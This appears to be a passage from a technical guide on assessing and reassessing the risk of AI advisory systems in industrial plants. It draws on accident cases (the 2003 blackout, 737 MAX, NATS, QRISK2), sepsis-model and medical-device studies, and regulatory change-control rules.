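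The Task Force notes that FirstEnergy could have set up an alarm for the failure of its alarm system, but had none. A sensible version would send a harmless test event through the whole alarm chain every five minutes and check that it appears on the operator's screen, which would have exposed the stalled program in about five minutes. Checking only that the program was running would not have been enough, because the restarted server passed that check at 15:08.

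### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a flight control function new to the 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed air meeting the wing at too steep an angle. The aircraft had one such sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the test after installation did not detect the error. According to extracts from the Indonesian investigators' report in World of Aviation (2019), a repair shop had already missed the miscalibration.

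On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew used the cut-out switches to turn off the motor it was using. They landed safely and reported several faults, but did not mention using the switches. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same fault and crashed into the sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, false readings from the left sensor triggered four nose-down commands, which the crew eventually could not counter. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts the death toll of the two 737 MAX crashes at 346, plus a diver who died while recovering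 bodies.

The Lion Air flight recorder logged a difference of about 21 degrees between the two sensors from the take-off run until the end of the recording. The error was detectable throughout the flight, but MCAS didn't compare the readings. Boeing had certified a sensor-comparison alert as a standard feature, but Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found it did not work on about 80% of the fleet. A plant that fits a second vibration sensor should therefore check that something compares the two readings and that the result reaches a person.

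The pilots were the last barrier, and the designers had assumed they would act quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, while Business Jet Traveler gives four. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots needed more than ten. The Lion Air crew were also dealing with several other alerts, and neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. In terms of the accident-frequency formula, the designers had assumed that pilots would have a high detection rate, although the measurement they had suggested a lower one.

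In the MAX cases, the Indonesian investigators and the House committee agree that MCAS was vulnerable because it depended on a single sensor. There is less agreement about who was to blame. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, accused Boeing of a lack of transparency and the US aviation regulator of serving the company's interests. The US accident investigators, NTSB (2023), objected to several findings in the Ethiopian final report and said human performance received too little attention in it. An assessor can rely on the sensor finding without taking a side in those disputes.

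Boeing and the regulator have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed. For a plant, this means a supplier's certificate does not replace a search for single points of failure.

### Two copies of one program in UK air traffic control

On 28 August 2023, NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the plan was valid. A European system had added waypoints (named points along the route) before passing the plan to NATS. NATS's software then had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace.

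The software found the entry point and searched for an exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. As a result, the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

That was impossible, so the system disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All automatic processing of flight plans stopped within about 20 seconds.

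The two systems were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. That arrangement protects well against a power cut but gave no protection against this fault, for which the beta factor was 100%. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, said the backup was mainly for hardware failures. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the main system.

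The failure of the NATS service was obvious at once, but the software error behind it had existed undetected long before. The design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names. The programmers didn't include the necessary logic, and the tests didn't reveal the omission. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one exposed the error.

Finding the cause took more than four hours. A message system kept the plan that had triggered the shutdown at the front of its queue and sent it again whenever engineers restored the connection, which shut the software down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS's design expert joined after more than three hours, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, after more than four. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it then found the solution within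 30 minutes. Calling the manufacturer earlier might have saved hours, although it said the NATS engineers had helped by ruling out several causes.

Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a busy period. They also had four hours of stored flight data, which became less accurate as flights changed. NATS and its European partners therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00, and lifted the last limits at 18:03. The review found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure, but the fallback had never had the capacity to keep flights on schedule.

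### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. Doctors use the score to decide whether to offer cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. In April 2016 the software company TPP found that the version in its SystmOne medical-records program had been using some patient data wrongly. *In full*, Geddes's letter from NHS England to general practices, warned that scores going back to 2009 might be inaccurate.

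The QRISK2 formula came from a statistical analysis of patient data, so a broad definition of AI like CISA's might include it. The formula was sound, but the ordinary software that supplied its inputs was faulty. SystmOne and QRISK2 used different sets of codes for medical conditions. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were missing and others had been matched wrongly. The calculator could therefore leave out a condition that was in the patient's record.

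The result still looked normal. Suppose a patient's true risk was 21% and the screen showed 18%. The threshold for statins was 20% until 2014, so before then that difference would have determined whether the doctor offered treatment. A doctor who used the online version, or who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details, would have got the right score, but the form was filled in automatically to save doctors that typing.

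The first warning also understated the problem. Pulse reports that the alert doctors received on 29 April covered only scores given since October 2015, a period of about half a year. That period grew to about seven years as the investigation continued. TPP put the number of patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices.

The UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients to be low. TPP said most of the errors were too small to change anyone's treatment. That is plausible because the average difference between old and new scores was small, but TPP was responsible for the software.

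Nobody could simply count the people who came to harm. Suppose the wrong scores had kept 1,000 people with a 20% risk off statins, and the drugs would have prevented a quarter of their heart attacks and strokes. About 200 of them would become ill within ten years, and treatment would have spared 50, or five a year. No doctor could tell which five. (These are invented figures, and the real number may have been much smaller.)

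### Three kinds of cost

An undetected error can cost a plant money through the immediate harm it does, the further harm it does while it goes unnoticed, and the work of rechecking decisions that relied on it. Assessors tend to think of the immediate harm, which is the easiest to picture.

| Case | What went unnoticed | For how long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | Alarms had stopped | 88 minutes | Immediate economic damage |
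| Lion Air 737 MAX | A sensor read 21 degrees wrong | Less than a day | 189 deaths |
| UK air traffic control | The code lacked a check for duplicate names | More than 15 million flight plans | Immediate disruption |
| QRISK2 | The calculator left out medical conditions | About seven years | Rechecking, and an unknown amount of illness |

The immediate harm was largest in the blackout and the crashes. The Task Force estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada lost a net 18.9 million working hours, and its GDP fell by 0.7% that August. The Civil Aviation Authority's review estimates the total cost of the air traffic failure at about £75 million to £100 million, including £65 million for the airlines. The failure affected more than 700,000 people. The authority's summary, *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review into August 2023 NATS Flight Planning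 System*, reports that cancellations affected 300,000 of them. The Independent reports 1,600 cancelled flights on the day and 400 more over the next few days, because aircraft and pilots were in the wrong places.

Harm from an undetected error can build up steadily or begin after a delay. The QRISK2 error could add a few wrong treatment decisions every week. At FirstEnergy, the missing alarms did no damage for the first 51 minutes, because until 15:05 the grid could have withstood the loss of any one of more than 800 components. After that, each lost line reduced the grid's margin while the operators thought nothing had changed. The absence of damage in the first hour is therefore weak evidence that an undetected fault is harmless.

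Rechecking patients was the most visible consequence of the QRISK2 fault. Practices had to review each affected patient, though often without an appointment. If each review took ten minutes, 260,000 reviews would take about 43,000 hours, or roughly 25 people working full time for a year. The NHS also had to trace patients who had moved to practices with different software.

Some decisions could not be rechecked properly. Geddes describes patients on statins whose new score was below the treatment threshold. The drugs had lowered their cholesterol, so nobody could tell whether they had never needed treatment or the treatment was working. Maintenance can destroy evidence in the same way. If a refinery replaces a bearing on a model's advice and scraps the old one, it can never find out whether the advice was right.

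Rechecking the 737 MAX was much more expensive. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* describes a 20-month worldwide grounding while Boeing and regulators changed the aircraft. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars.

For a fault that does harm at a steady rate, the three parts add up like this:

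Total cost = A + t × (h + n × k)

Here A is the immediate harm, t the number of months until discovery, h the further harm per month, n the number of decisions per month that rely on the system, and k the cost of rechecking one decision. The total further harm and the total cost of rechecking both grow with t, while A stays fixed. At the refinery, the system makes 2,000 recommendations a year and each takes 15 minutes to check, so rechecking them all takes 500 hours if a fault is found after a year and about 42 hours if it is found after a month.

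NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could replace 80% of the automatic system's capacity during the busiest seven months, for £10.75 million a year. The failure cost seven to nine times that amount, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if manual entry prevented the whole loss from such a failure at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to introduce more errors. The review agreed that a full manual replacement wasn't justified, but recommended that NATS improve engineering cover at busy times and review where its backups should use different software.

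### Which lessons carry over to AI

The lesson about backups applies most directly to AI systems because it doesn't depend on how the software works internally. It holds even for a language model that chooses its words partly at random, since differently worded answers can contain the same error.

AI tools also need end-to-end tests, because a tool that ranks or summarises alarms can stop updating while its last summary stays on the screen. Similarly, some of FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling with a flat line after the computers behind them had locked up. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed the charts.

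AI errors may be harder to recognise than the error that stopped NATS's software. That error broke the simple rule that an aircraft must enter a country's airspace before leaving it. Bad advice about an inspection is more likely to resemble the incorrect QRISK2 scores, which were plausible and appeared where doctors expected them. If so, the assessor should allow for late discovery and expensive rechecking.

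Repairs are also likely to differ. NATS could filter out flight plans like the one that caused the failure, TPP could correct the list of codes, and both could then test the specific change. A model that underestimates wear in one type of bearing has no single line of code to correct, and Adelard warns that retraining can change its behaviour elsewhere. The plant may then have to recheck recommendations unrelated to the original fault.

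For each recommendation, the plant should store the input data, the model version, the output and what staff did next, so that it can recheck the recommendation later. TPP could list the affected patients and calculate new scores because their medical records still existed. However, the new scores used recent data, so part of any change could come from the patient growing older or falling ill, which made the effect of the old error hard to isolate.

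None of these investigations concerned advice from an AI model, so they don't show whether such advice has caused a major industrial accident. A lack of official findings would not settle the question either, because final reports can take years. The Ethiopian investigators published their final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. At that pace, the final report on an accident in October 2026 would appear in mid-2030.

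Investigators would also have to discover that a model was involved. If the refinery's records show only that the planner postponed the inspection, investigators may attribute the fire to a planning error. Claims that AI caused an incident will often come from people with a stake in the answer, including suppliers, competitors and lawyers. The assessor should look for a log of what the system produced and evidence that someone acted on it, then ask whether a correct output would have prevented the harm. Without this support, AI's role in the incident is only an allegation. The incident can still suggest a scenario to analyse, but it should not be counted in an estimate of how often AI causes accidents.

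### What case reports leave out

Investigators know that a blackout followed the phone calls to FirstEnergy, so the calls look like obvious warnings, but operators answered them on what seemed an ordinary summer afternoon. Hindsight also affects judgements about what engineers should have foreseen. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft said that nobody could reasonably have predicted the flight plan that stopped the system, because it required an unusual combination of four conditions. The review still expected testing to have shown whether the software met the requirement on duplicate names. Both views can be right, since engineers can test for a known weakness without predicting the event that will expose it.

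Investigators also choose how far back to look for a cause, so two sound reports that answer different questions can give different causes for the same accident. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the North American body responsible for grid reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looks instead to the decisions of people and organisations. This approach can help prevent another blackout, but an assessor will learn little from it about how often alarm programs fail.

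Selection bias is a larger problem for anyone estimating a probability, because investigators study accidents and the same errors often cause none. FirstEnergy staff said that the alarm program had failed before, though not in the same way, and none of those failures blacked out the Northeast. If there were five earlier failures, one in six led to disaster, but if there were 500, only one in 501 did. The accident-frequency formula requires this number, the chance that an error puts the plant in danger, and the blackout alone is not enough to estimate it.

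The Lion Air flight to Jakarta shows how a harmless outcome can be overlooked. The aircraft had the same faulty sensor as on the flight that crashed, but the crew found a way to control it. If mechanics had happened to replace the sensor that night, there might have been little record of the problem beyond a few lines in a maintenance log. An assessor who collected only crashes would have counted the fatal flight and missed the earlier crew's recovery.

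The air traffic case is unusual because it includes a count of successes, 15 million flight plans without this failure. By the 3/n rule, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 5 million. If those plans had arrived over six years, the record would still be compatible with one such failure every two years. To get better figures for its own AI system, a plant has to record the total number of recommendations, the errors that staff catch and the errors that turn out to be harmless.

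## Studies of deployed systems over time and when to repeat the assessment

A plant can log every recommendation and correction and still have no record of the errors nobody noticed. If the refinery's planner caught 8 hazardous errors last year, the log looks the same whether the model made 10 (an 80% detection rate) or 80 (a 10% detection rate). The number of caught errors can also fall because the planner is checking less. Someone therefore has to look deliberately for missed errors and for signs that an old assessment no longer fits the plant.

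### Estimating the errors nobody noticed

Suppose two engineers separately review the same batch of old recommendations. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists, so together they have found 50 different errors. The second engineer found 20 of the first engineer's 40, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If her 30 are half of the total, the batch contains 60 errors, and 10 are still unseen:

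estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals they catch again. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 70 total errors, so between 0 and 20 errors may be unseen.

The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent. Both engineers will find the obvious errors, which makes the overlap large and the estimate low. If the batch contained another 50 errors that were too subtle for either engineer to find, the three counts would be the same and the true total would be 110. The estimate can be too high if one engineer knows bearings and the other knows seals, because their lists will overlap less.

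Data on medical devices allow a rough test of the method. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in two collections of safety reports, one from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and one of manufacturers' notices in 18 European countries. They also knew which 43 devices had been recalled. Of these, 15 were in the European notices, 14 were in the FDA reports, and 8 were in both. The method would give an estimate of 15 × 14 / 8, or about 26 recalled devices, with 5 in neither collection, but 22 were actually in neither.

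The two collections were poor substitutes for independent reviewers, because some devices may never have been on sale in Europe and a search by name can miss reports. But two engineers from the same maintenance department may also overlook the same things, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

The planted errors described earlier give another estimate of how many real errors the planner misses. If the planner catches 30 of 50 planted errors (60%) and 12 equally subtle real ones in the same period, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which about 8 got through. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody has thought of, because nobody can plant them.

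An audit can find such errors if it compares the model's output with the physical equipment, for example by opening a sample of bearings. A random sample is inefficient when errors are rare. If 1 recommendation in 200 is wrong, an audit of 200 has a 37% chance of finding no errors. By the 3/n rule, a clean audit of that size is still consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%, or 30 errors a year. The plant will learn more by checking a larger share of the recommendations for unusual bearings and weighting the results by how common each type is.

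The sample must include pumps that the model rated as healthy. If technicians open only the pumps the model flags, they will find its false alarms but not the wear it missed.

### The Epic sepsis model from 2021 to 2026

Hospitals provide one of the longest public records of an AI adviser in use. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

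Most studies of the model report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an outside test covering 38,455 hospital stays, found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In the outside test, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

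Part of the problem was that the developers had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, as the Michigan researchers explained. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspected the model's data contained traces of the clinicians' suspicions. A hospital that checked only whether the model agreed with its doctors could therefore have been pleased with a model that told its doctors little they didn't already know.

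Epic's sepsis model also performed poorly beyond Michigan. TechTarget describes a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it prospectively on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It did better than the original at all four. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these systems.

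| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds show why a result from one site is a poor guide to another. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four were using slightly different models under the name "version 2".

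The last row of the table describes a missing output. The model can't produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The AUC doesn't measure the model's performance on these patients, who made up almost a third of Michigan's sepsis cases.

The way researchers count alerts can matter as much as the version of the model. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for every true one rose to 24. The usual per-stay method takes a sepsis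 patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, so it doesn't count a false alert three days earlier.

Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after each one. In the same study, an eight-hour mute reduced the AUC to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been useful. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, which it did in their simulation. A hospital that mutes alerts should also count the true warnings it hides. The figure of 0.62 may understate the model's performance, since it comes from one regional hospital network that had not tuned the model. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours.

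Both studies counted sepsis only if the patient's doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a case, the patient counted as healthy, just as a worn bearing counts as healthy if nobody inspects it. Alerts can also raise a model's measured accuracy, because they prompt doctors to place the orders that define a case. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this effect because the hospitals ran the model without showing its scores to staff.

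By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. An assessment can become outdated even if nothing on site changes, because the case for keeping an old model weakens once a better one is available.

### How changing conditions cause drift

A model can lose accuracy even if every input stays within the range of its training data. Adelard points out that performance depends on how often each kind of input occurs, because training favours the common kinds. In the earlier example, a pump model errs on 1 in 1,000 ordinary bearings and 1 in 10 unusual ones. If 4% of the recommendations concern unusual bearings, the overall error rate is about 1 in 200, or 10 errors a year. If the refinery buys more pumps with unusual bearings and their share of the recommendations rises to 10%, the rate becomes about 1 in 92, or 22 errors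 a year, even though the model and the old pumps haven't changed.

The original sepsis model's performance similarly depended on its patients. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The pandemic changed the mix of patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic and found that alerts rose even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

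New conditions do not always reduce accuracy. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 encounters at another system's emergency departments in 2020 and 2021, and its AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960. This study and the comparison between hospitals show how much the setting matters, but not how fast a model drifts, because neither followed one model at one site for years. An assessor has no general figure for the rate of drift and has to monitor it locally.

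For the pump model, warning signs that are easy to monitor include the share of unusual bearings, the number of sensors that send no data and the share of pumps rated as healthy. CISA warns that changes to a production process can also affect a model, so a planned process change should prompt a check before anyone sees a decline.

The planner's refusals are harder to interpret. If they fall from 5% of recommendations to 1%, the model may have improved or the planner may have stopped checking them. Adelard notes that users may keep trusting a system because it performed well in the past. Planting errors in the recommendations can help distinguish these explanations.

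Suppliers can make a model more resistant to drift through their choice of training data. Adelard explains that training on a narrow range of data may give better accuracy at first, while a broader range may give better accuracy when conditions change. A buyer who compares products only by their accuracy on the pumps as they are now may choose the one that loses the most accuracy later.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

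Recalls give some idea of when problems are discovered. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of FDA clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the same process.

They estimate that 96.6% of devices were free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. So about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that. Ren and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. The early peak is a reason to check a new system more often in its first year or two. It doesn't prove that older systems are safer, since people may stop looking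 as closely.

Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. However, an AI device can be recalled for problems outside its AI. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Among recalled devices, the most commonly reported problems were with how people used them. A model that is as accurate as its manufacturer promised can still cause harm when used by people the manufacturer didn't expect.

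*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) reports that about half of the devices had a clinical performance study when the FDA approved them, and a quarter were explicitly reported to have none. Some buyers therefore first learn how well a device performs in clinical use during their first year with it. Devices without a study were recalled more often, at 7.8% compared with 2.6% for those with one. Careful manufacturers may both run studies and build better products, so the study itself may not explain the difference.

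These totals are minimums because Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if the manufacturer had labelled them as recalls. The totals therefore exclude any dangerous error that a supplier corrected without labelling the update a recall.

### Loss of manual skill

The people who work with a model change too. CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in operational technology, but the best-known measurement of this loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that began to use AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel.

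The study covered only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, this fell to 145 of 648 (22.4%), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain part of the decline. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or become less attentive when the AI was off. Either would be a problem for a plant that relies on a manual fallback.

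A fallback that passed its test when the refinery installed the model may fail a year later, even with the same technicians. The plant could ask them to inspect some pumps every month without seeing the model's ratings and to record what they find. This would both give them practice and measure their performance, although the colonoscopy study doesn't show how much practice would be enough.

### Updates that improve the average

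Retraining can alter a model's behaviour in unrelated places, so engineers can't retest only the parts that a change affects, as they usually do with conventional software. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. Predicting the effects of a change isn't feasible, so engineers should expect each update to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. Adelard concludes that an update is likely to require complete retesting, and a new hazard analysis if the tests reveal new kinds of error.

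Much of the cost of repeated assessment arises only once. Establishing the right answers for 3,000 test cases might take an engineer most of a year, as in the earlier example. Those answers remain right when the model changes, so a computer can run the new version on the same cases overnight. The plant still has to add cases as its equipment changes, and it should keep the test cases from the supplier, who might otherwise train the model on them.

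Assessors need to compare the old and new versions' results case by case, because an average can hide new dangers. Suppose the old version gets 920 of 1,000 cases right. The update corrects 30 of the 80 errors but gets 20 cases wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, which the supplier announces as an improvement.

The planner now faces 50 familiar errors and 20 unfamiliar ones. After years with the old version, the planner knows, for instance, that it is unreliable on vertical pumps, and always checks those. Nobody yet knows where the new version is unreliable. If the planner catches 80% of familiar errors and 30% of unfamiliar ones, the undetected errors are:

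old version: 80 × 0.2 = 16

new version: 50 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.7 = 24

The more accurate model lets through half as many errors again. To break even, the planner would have to catch 70% of the unfamiliar errors from the first day. (The 80% and 30% are invented, but the experiments described earlier found differences as large between obvious and subtle errors.)

The improvement is also less certain than it looks. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 among the 50 changed cases would occur by chance about one time in five.

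A supplier that tests only the bearings it meant to improve will see the 30 corrections and none of the new errors. The plant should review every new error before it accepts an update, and keep a set of dangerous cases that every new version must get right, whatever its average performance. It should also tell the planner which cases changed.

Systems that keep learning in use are harder still to assess, because there is no finished version to test. Adelard considers them acceptable only where the plant could tolerate any behaviour they might develop.

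### Models on a supplier's servers

A plant that runs its own copy of a model decides when to update it. With a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change the behaviour without anyone at the plant installing anything, either by replacing the model behind an unchanged product name or by altering the instructions and filters around it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy on a test of whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%. The model is old and refineries don't need it to identify primes, but users of the general product name could have been moved from one version to the other without choosing to.

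Many suppliers let customers request a fixed version, which keeps the model from changing until the supplier retires that version. The plant then has to assess a replacement by the supplier's deadline. If a full reassessment takes 12 weeks and the supplier gives 60 days' notice, the plant has to work without the model for more than three weeks or use a replacement it hasn't finished testing. The contract should therefore require a notice period longer than the reassessment. The plant can also begin testing the next version while the old one is still available.

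Sending the same test questions every day can reveal changes that the supplier doesn't announce. If a change breaks 2% of cases, a set of 50 questions has a 64% chance of including at least one broken case, and a set of 150 has a 95% chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so staff should compare the rate of wrong answers over several days rather than react to every difference in wording.

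If the supplier provides the model's files, the plant can run a copy indefinitely, even if the supplier retires the model. The plant then has to maintain the servers and fix security faults itself, and the copy's performance will still drift as the plant changes.

### What should trigger a reassessment

Few changes require the whole assessment again. The table lists the main triggers and the parts that each one puts in doubt.

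| Trigger | Example at the refinery | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retrains the pump model | The full accuracy test, the case-by-case comparison, the hazard analysis for new kinds of error, and the detection rate |
| New supplier | Another company's model replaces the old one | The whole assessment, from the inventory record onwards |
| New data source | New vibration sensors | The accuracy test on the new data, and the search for shared sensors, cables and servers |
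| New permission | The model may move inspection dates itself | The level of AI involvement, the hazard analysis, the output limits and the time available to correct an error |
| New operating condition | The pumps run hotter and faster | The accuracy test for the new condition, the time from wear to failure, and the consequences |
| New group of users | Contractors take over the planning | The detection rate, the training and the fallback exercise |
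| Incident or near miss | A bearing fails on a pump rated as healthy | The list of scenarios, the barriers involved, and past recommendations that may contain the same error |
| Fixed date | Twelve months since the last review | The inventory, the permissions in use, an audit sample, planted errors and the fallback exercise |

The risk from a new permission is easy to underestimate because the model's accuracy stays the same. In the earlier accident-frequency example, if the model is allowed to change the dates without review, all 10 hazardous errors a year take effect instead of 2. The accident frequency rises from one in 500 years to one in 100.

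An error that somebody caught in time, like the sensor fault on the Lion Air flight to Jakarta, should count as an incident for this purpose. So should a supplier's warning about the same model at another site.

Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each break 2 cases in 1,000, each one may look too minor for a full review, but together they could break 20. The plant should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed, not only with the previous one.

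Reviews on fixed dates are meant to catch changes that nobody noticed, such as a slow shift in the mix of bearings or a planner who has gradually stopped checking. On average, a hidden fault lasts for half the interval between tests, so the interval should depend on how much harm the fault could do in that time. Given the early peak in recalls, reviews after one, three, six and twelve months, then every year, seem a reasonable start for a system like the pump model.

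Many of the changes that trigger a reassessment are made in departments that have never seen the risk assessment. The purchasing department changes suppliers, IT staff grant permissions, and managers bring in contractors. Adding a question about AI to the forms those departments already use is more likely to alert the assessor to these changes than a rule in a safety manual.

### Three sets of rules on change

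Regulators and standards bodies have had to decide which changes to a system need a new review. The FDA lets a manufacturer of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will retrain and test the model, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could use images from new scanners to retrain a model that reads X-rays, provided the new version passes the tests in the plan.

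The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. They need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to check that they meet the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. An operator who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties, so a plant that retrains a system it bought could become subject to them unexpectedly.

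Under IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard, engineers must analyse the safety impact of any change to a safety-related system before making it, even if the change was planned. If the change affects safety, they must return to the earliest development stage it affects and repeat the work from there.

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes planned in advance | No new application if the manufacturer follows the authorised plan | Not a substantial modification if the original assessment covers them | Still need an impact analysis |
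| Other changes | A new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A new conformity assessment if they affect compliance or the intended purpose | An impact analysis, then repeated work from the earliest affected stage |
| Main weakness for AI | The tests in the plan may miss new errors | Somebody must judge whether an unpredictable change affects compliance | Engineers can't trace the effects of retraining |

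Adelard's argument poses the biggest problem for impact analysis, which saves work only if engineers can show that a change leaves part of the system unaffected. They can't show this for a retrained model, so they usually have to test the whole model again. The standard still helps with changes to other parts of the system, such as a new alarm or a different cable, whose effects engineers can trace.

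Plans agreed in advance avoid this difficulty because they rely on measuring the new version rather than predicting how it will behave. But their value depends on the tests they use. If a plan requires only a higher average, the update that fixes 30 cases and breaks 20 would pass. A plan could also limit the number of newly broken cases and allow none in the dangerous group.

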